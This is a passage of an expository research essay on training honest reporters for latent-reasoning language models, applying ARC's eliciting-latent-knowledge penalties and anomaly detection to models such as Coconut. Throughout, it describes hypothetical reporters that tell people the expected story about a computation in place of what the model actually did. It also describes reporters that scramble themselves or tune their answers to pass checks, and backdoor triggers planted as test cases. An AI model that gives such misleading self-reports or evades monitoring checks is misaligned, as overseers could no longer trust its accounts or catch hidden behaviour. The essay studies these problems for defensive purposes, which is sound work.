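Scoring reports on the hard problems would take some care, because a reasoner may solve them differently from easy ones. According to *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), CODI held the intermediate results of three- and four-step chains in its latent thoughts, and changing them affected the answer. On chains of seven and nine steps, it mainly held the late results. A reporter trained on short chains might fill in the missing early steps, making its report look more complete than an honest one. The scoring should therefore accept a report that omits steps the reasoner never represented.

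### Hidden facts that researchers can name

Almost all of these experiments needed known answers, so the researchers hid something they could write down, such as Bob's rule, a stolen diamond or a secret errand. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training text nor its prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its hidden states.

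Knowing the secret makes the search easier. The researchers know which question to ask and that it has an answer in ordinary words. They can also use the answers to decide how to present their methods, as Roger and colleagues did when they used the true labels to choose which techniques to include in the main part of their paper. In real use, nobody would have those labels, and an auditor might not think to ask about the right thing.

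Planting a fact may also make it unusually easy to find. Training a model on a name or trigger that always goes with the same behaviour favours a consistent representation of that difference, which suits a linear probe. A habit that develops gradually over many kinds of problem could take a different form in each. So a method that finds planted facts could miss habits that arise on their own, even if people could easily describe them.

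The bloggers' gender and the shortcuts in graph puzzles are partial exceptions, because no researcher planted them. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* found that Coconut's shortcuts grew during training. During the second and third stages, the model's accuracy rose, but its score for following edits to the puzzle fell by 42.3 percentage points. These shortcuts would be better test cases than leaked answers added by researchers.

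Researchers could also have one team plant a fact and another look for it without knowing what it is. The second team would have to choose its own questions, as a real auditor does. But the planted fact would still be one that people can put into words, so the test would leave out any reasoning steps that have no human counterpart.

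## Training penalties meant to rule out the human simulator

Experiments like these can detect a human simulator, but they don't turn it into a translator. More known-answer cases won't do that either, because both reporters already match the labels. Christiano and colleagues first look for labels that would separate the two reporters. After finding a counterexample to every source of labels they can think of, they turn to penalties on how a reporter computes its answer.

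### Why better labels aren't enough

Labels from an operator who tries to fool other people don't rule out the human simulator, because a reporter can imitate a more thorough person. The next proposal is to have AI assistants teach people the science they are missing, so that they can label attacks they wouldn't otherwise understand. Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, may acquire some knowledge with fewer resources than any method people could follow. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. With the same resources, people would still miss some of what the predictor knows.

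They also imagine using gradient descent to search for the model of the world that predicts the videos best, and having people adopt it. People would then know what the predictor knows. But the best model may not include diamonds or robbers, in which case a person who adopted it could use it to label only the video.

Penalties leave the labels alone and change what training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda R$$

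Here *L*₍labels₎ is the reporter's error on the labels, *R* is the penalty and λ is the penalty's weight. With clean labels, training favours the reporter with the lower *R*. With errors like those in the pens example, λ*R* must be lower for the translator than for the human simulator by more than the errors add to the translator's *L*₍labels₎.

### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the vault, while a translator only needs the rules that link human concepts to the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising complicated reporters, for example by keeping their weights small. They also suggest training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question, so that each reporter would need even fewer rules.

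Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's can keep increasing. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Suppose people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a simulator only has to store how the objects behave. The patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, but the description of the objects' behaviour grows more slowly, so the simulator eventually becomes simpler than the translator.

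When a language model reports its own reasoning, a complexity penalty may favour the human simulator from the start, because the model already knows how people explain discount problems and using that knowledge adds almost nothing to the reporter's complexity. Christiano and colleagues recognise that a reporter could reuse a predictor's knowledge of people, but they concentrate on a reporter that builds its own model of people because they expect that case to be harder to rule out. In a self-report, however, reuse is the obvious solution for training to find.

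If a reporter only has to answer a narrow question, such as "Did you calculate this or recall it?", and every training example is a calculation, the simplest reporter always answers "calculated". A complexity penalty would favor that reporter unless the training set also contained recalled answers.

### Computation time

A simulator has to work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing reporters for the computation they use. With a predictor of 10¹³ nodes, even looking things up might take a lot of computation. But the translator can also reuse more of the predictor's work as the predictor grows, so it might still use less computation than the simulator.

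This carries over well to reasoning, because the reasoner has already solved the problem, while a simulator has to work out its own solution. In an invented puzzle, a list gives 100 rooms and the room that each one's door leads to. No two doors lead to the same room. The reasoner starts in room 17, goes through 40 doors and says where it ends up, storing each room it passes through in a separate latent thought. The reporter then has to name one of those rooms. In the table, reading one latent thought or one list entry counts as one look-up.

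| Room the reporter has to name | Translator | Simulator working forwards from room 17 | Simulator working backwards from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 doors | 1 | 5 | 35 |
| After 20 doors | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| After 35 doors | 1 | 35 | 5 |

If the penalty is 0.01 per look-up, a question about the twentieth room incurs a penalty of 0.01 for the translator and 0.20 for the best simulator. Both give the right room, so training would favor the translator. The translator's advantage is much smaller for questions near either end, because a simulator that knows the answer can start from the closer end.

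Some problems are hard to solve but easy to explain once the answer is known. Suppose the reasoner has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. It tries the prime numbers in order and succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83 × 97. Both numbers are 7 away from 90, so a simulator that sees this answer can write that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A person might well have found this solution, and writing it takes a few sums. A translator that reported the failed attempts would have to read all 22 of them, so the penalty would favour the simulator.

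The pens problems are too easy for the penalty to help. A simulator needs two multiplications to produce the textbook solution, and a translator may need about as much work to find the right number in the latent thoughts. So the penalty favours the translator only on problems that the reasoner can solve but that take a lot of computation to explain afterwards, even with the answer in view. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that an encrypted message, though hard to decode, gives neither reporter an advantage if neither the predictor nor a person can read it.

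Training on a mixture of problems could also produce a hybrid reporter that reads the latent thoughts for questions about rooms and writes the textbook solution for questions about prices. Christiano and colleagues would still count this as progress, because training would have forced the reporter to learn how to translate. They hope people could then separate the translation from the reporter's other tricks, but they put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this below 50%.

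Christiano and colleagues point out that a time penalty works only if the reporter's weights control how long it spends computing. An ordinary transformer doesn't meet this condition, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether it is translating or simulating. A looped transformer that can stop early, like the one from Maryland, would meet it, so developers could penalize it for each pass.

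### Reports before the answer exists

The SmartVault predictor works out what happens to the diamond before it works out what the camera will show. A human simulator needs the predicted camera footage, which the predictor computes last, or "downstream". Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the hidden states it reads. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

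In their example, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. A translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has inferred the rip, because it isn't clear until then that a person would notice.

Their counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter trained to answer quickly could answer "safe" at that point. It might follow the rule "stop when either the diamond is safe or a person will believe it is", which would never be wrong on the training examples.

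A latent reasoner like Coconut produces its latent thoughts in order, so developers don't need a penalty to keep the reporter away from later ones. They can stop the reasoner after latent thought *k* of *K* and ask for a report at once:

$$r_k\sim p(r\mid x,\,z_1,\dots,z_k),\qquad k<K$$

Here *x* is the question, the *z*'s are the latent thoughts so far and *r*ₖ is the report. In the search for the factors of 8,051, suppose that each latent thought tries one prime and that the developers ask for a report after the third. A translator would report that 2, 3 and 5 have failed. A simulator couldn't tell the story about 90 and 7 without solving the problem itself, because it builds that story from the factors 83 and 97, which the model hasn't found yet.

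A penalty on reading late states blocks explanations that work backwards from the answer, but not a simulator that predicts the expected solution from the question. In the pens example, that simulator can report 36 before the first latent thought exists. It still matches all 1,000 labels and reports 36 on the leaked problems, where the reasoner may have held 27 from the beginning. A person's belief about the vault depends on footage that comes last, whereas their expectation about a reasoning problem depends mostly on the question, which comes first. The penalty would therefore do nothing to discourage this simulator and might favour it over the translator.

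Early reports prevent the simulator from fitting its report to the answer. Suppose the reasoner forgets the discount and answers 36. A simulator that had seen this answer could report that the reasoner forgot the discount. One that had to report the solution beforehand would already have said that the price was 27. The mismatch would expose it, but only on problems the reasoner gets wrong.

Two other conditions have to hold for early reports to help. First, the answer must be absent at step *k*. On logic puzzles, though, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent reasoners could usually answer with no latent thoughts. Developers could check by making the reasoner answer at step *k* and keeping only the problems where that answer differs from its final one. Second, the reporter must have too little computation to finish the problem itself. If the reasoner has four latent thoughts left and the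 report is 20 tokens long, the reporter makes 20 passes through its layers, which may be enough to work out the answer and explain it. Asking for a single number would allow far fewer passes.

### Reporters that fit many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that decides whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor are equal. It would produce gibberish if connected to a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A simulator only needs to find the videos, so it would give sensible answers with any predictor that represented them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with.

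For latent reasoning, developers could train five copies of Coconut from different random starting points and connect one reporter to each in turn. A simulator would give the textbook solution every time, so its penalty would be log 5, or about 1.6. A translator that worked only with its own reasoner would have a penalty of log 1, or 0. This method would fail if the five copies learned similar codes, which is quite likely if they all started from GPT-2 and trained on the same solutions. A good translator might then work with several copies and be penalized for it.

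The general counterexample is a simulator that inspects the predictor before answering and gives nonsense if some detail looks unfamiliar. It therefore fits only one predictor and avoids the penalty. The inspection takes very little computation, but the simulator has to store what the right predictor looks like, which might make it more complicated than the translator. Christiano and colleagues reply that some huge predictors are simple to describe. For example, a model of physics might track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

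Trained language models seem unlikely to be that simple, and Christiano and colleagues think this penalty shows significant promise when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. Self-reports don't meet that condition, because a self-reporter has the same weights as the reasoner, or nearly the same. It may therefore be able to recognise its own latent thoughts without storing anything extra.

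### Inconsistency across inputs

A simulator handles each case separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a reporter's answers about nearly identical scenes, such as two with the same tampering, visible in one and hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when a person could see it is probably a simulator.

They also consider a subtler sign of tampering. Suppose the SmartVault sometimes reads one memory location repeatedly, which helps corrupt the camera. For plans that do this, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance. A person would notice the memory reads but see nothing special in them, and would give each event a 1% chance.

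The diamond appears safe in about half of these cases. When it does, the simulator reasons as the person would and treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, so across all the cases it gives each about a 25% chance. It almost never reports both, because either one explains the video. If the two events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). A translator would report them as independent, with the predictor's own probabilities. The negative correlation in the simulator's answers comes from how a person infers causes from the video, so a penalty could target it.

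A simulator might learn to hide these patterns by searching for the checks people are likely to run and adjusting its answers to pass them. That takes extra computation, and Christiano and colleagues compare it to a result about interactive proofs, in which two witnesses who can't communicate find it much harder to lie than one would, because neither knows what the other has been asked. Even so, they suspect that a cheating strategy always exists and that it would sometimes take little computation. They call their argument for this "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some check would favour honesty.

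If developers apply this penalty carelessly to reports of reasoning, it penalises the translator instead of the simulator. On the 1,000 pens problems, the simulator always reports the same method, while the translator correctly reports a different one 10 times, so a rule that similar problems should get similar reports would count against the translator. Questioning two copies of the simulator separately wouldn't catch it either, because both would report the textbook solution and agree.

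Developers would do better to compare reports with the reasoner's behaviour on changed questions. If the number of pens rises to twenty and the answer stays at 27, a report of ordinary multiplication no longer fits. A simulator that sees the new answer could say that the reasoner misread twenty as twelve, but that explanation becomes much less plausible if the answer is also 27 for eight, fifteen and thirty pens.

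### Proposals from the contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked the public for ways to train an honest reporter. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, mostly in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Every family of proposals it describes has a counterexample, but several suit latent reasoning better than the vault example.

#### Looking for imitated human thought

One group of entrants proposed detecting a simulator from its hidden states. If a reporter contains a model of how people think, its hidden states should help a second model predict what people will do, including when they will be unsure. Training could penalise the reporter for providing this help. The Alignment Research Center replies that a simulator could be scrambled to hide this information. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its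 outputs. The penalty has a more basic flaw for latent reasoning. Every reporter built from a language model contains a great deal of information about how people think, so the penalty would apply to translators as well as simulators.

In another proposal, the predictor pauses partway through its computation, describes the situation in human terms to a second model that reasons as a person would, and uses the result to continue. The predictor should get the most useful help when its description is honest. A latent reasoner could do the same by writing down part of its work for another model to continue, which would restore some of the chain of thought that latent reasoning removed.

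The Alignment Research Center objects that honesty may not be the best way to get useful work out of the second model. The predictor could describe an invented world in which a computer's output determines what happens next. The second model would then run whatever calculation the predictor needed, and the description would have almost nothing to do with reality.

#### Showing the reporter less

Several entrants wanted to limit what the reporter can read. It might read only a few of the predictor's hidden states, or a compressed version that contains enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. SELR similarly hides the question and gives its second run only the latent thoughts.

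If the reporter can choose what to read, a few states may be enough to determine what a person will believe but not what is true. If the developers fix the choice in advance, an honest reporter may not find what it needs, because the predictor might store the same kind of fact in a different place each time. A compressor can also cheat by keeping only what a person would conclude. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this compression is always practical and says it does make a bad reporter's job harder. On the pens problems, this compression would be easy because "the usual method, 36, then 27" is shorter than almost any record of what the reasoner did.

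#### Following a model as it changes

Another prize-winning idea is to train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and to penalise large changes from one reporter to the next. Translating for a very simple predictor may be easier than simulating a person, so the first reporter could be honest. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest, while switching to simulation might require a larger one.

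Coconut's training already follows this pattern, since each stage replaces one more written step with latent thoughts. Developers could start with a reporter that repeats the written steps and update it slightly at each stage, just after the model stops writing the step the reporter has to describe.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, unrelated way of making predictions and slowly comes to rely on it. The translator needs a new part to describe the second method as soon as it appears, even if the predictor barely uses it at first, and simulating a person may be simpler. Coconut seems vulnerable to this, since *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* found that its shortcuts grew during training. A reporter could keep describing the written steps while the model gradually stopped using them.

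#### Changing the state to match a different report

One entrant proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor. Developers pick a different answer to a question, find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, rerun the rest of the computation, and check whether the new reports are consistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center describes a simulator that could pass this test. It treats any change to an unimportant part of the state as a coded instruction to report a different scenario. The smallest edit would then be a change to the code, and the simulator would generate reports consistent with the new scenario.

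The simulator has less room for this trick in arithmetic than in the vault, where it could always claim that someone had tampered with the camera. Suppose developers look for the smallest change that turns "2.25" into "2.50" in a report about the pens. If the reporter reads the number the reasoner uses, the reasoner's answer should rise from 27 to 30. If the change affects only a code, the answer stays at 27, and the simulator has to explain how 12 × 2.50 came to 27.

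A continuity penalty suits reasoning much less well. It was proposed to penalize reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed. But a small difference can make a reasoner switch methods, and its report should then change sharply too.

### Several reporters at once

Each penalty fails in a different situation, so Christiano and colleagues would combine them if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters, each with its own mix of penalties and labels, and reject any plan that even one reporter flagged as tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will usually give the answer a person would have given, so a minority that reports something worse deserves attention. Some contest entrants instead proposed keeping the reporters that agree with one another, which would select the simulators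 if most of the reporters are simulators.

For latent reasoning, the same rule would flag a run when any reporter said that the reasoner had recalled its answer. Using more reporters would therefore tend to produce more false alarms. If ten reporters each wrongly flag 2% of honest runs, and their mistakes are independent, the group wrongly flags about 18% of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Christiano and colleagues also expect the approach to fail for large enough models that run their own learning or planning processes.

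Nobody appears to have published a test of the five penalties on reporters of latent reasoning, including in 2025 and 2026. The closest recent work is SELR, which changes the reporter's input, and *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, which changes its training data. Neither penalizes a reporter for computation time or compares its reports across several reasoners. Such tests would take fairly little compute on small models like Coconut.

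### From penalties to explanations

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited by an idea that was only loosely a penalty. A translator and a simulator may both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own states are, while the simulator searches for a consistent story. A training method that could trace why the answers were consistent could reject the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they couldn't yet define a "reason".

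By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center had made this its main approach, in the form of mechanistic anomaly detection, its check on whether a model produced an output for the normal reason. In symbols, *f* measures some feature of the output, such as whether the predicted video shows a diamond, and *D* is a set of trusted cases. For a new case *x*\*, the method asks how much of the difference

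$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary within *D*. If a new mechanism accounts for much of it, the case is an anomaly. The method uses no reporter, so there is no human simulator to rule out.

The Alignment Research Center suggested backdoors as a clean test. Researchers train a model to behave differently when an input contains a trigger, and a detector that has seen only ordinary inputs has to recognise the triggered ones. Ramjee's GPT-2 with planted immoral reasoning could provide such a test for latent thoughts. Researchers would give the detector only runs without the trigger, then check whether it flagged triggered runs as abnormal even though their answers were harmless.

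Early results from ordinary language models are mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that look for unusual internal features in models that, much like those of Mallen and colleagues, were trained to behave differently in some contexts. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across every model and task.

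In 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still presented anomaly detection as the most promising way to tell one mechanism from another. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by one of the Center's researchers, describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has managed to turn the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher doesn't think anyone at the Center can spell out how it would work.

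The Center now concentrates on estimating how a model will behave from its weights, without relying on samples of its output. For simple networks with random weights, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs. The rule behind this work is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Training a reporter on cases with known answers and trusting it on other cases breaks that rule.

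A model's weights could be as hard to interpret as the code of the contest's scrambled simulator, in which case studying them after training might reveal nothing about how the model works. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. Coconut's stages would be a good place to try this, because developers know which written step each stage removes.

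Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a plan to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then build a better loss from those predictions. The plan works only if good explanations exist for everything a network computes, which he thinks is very likely, and if finding them is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.
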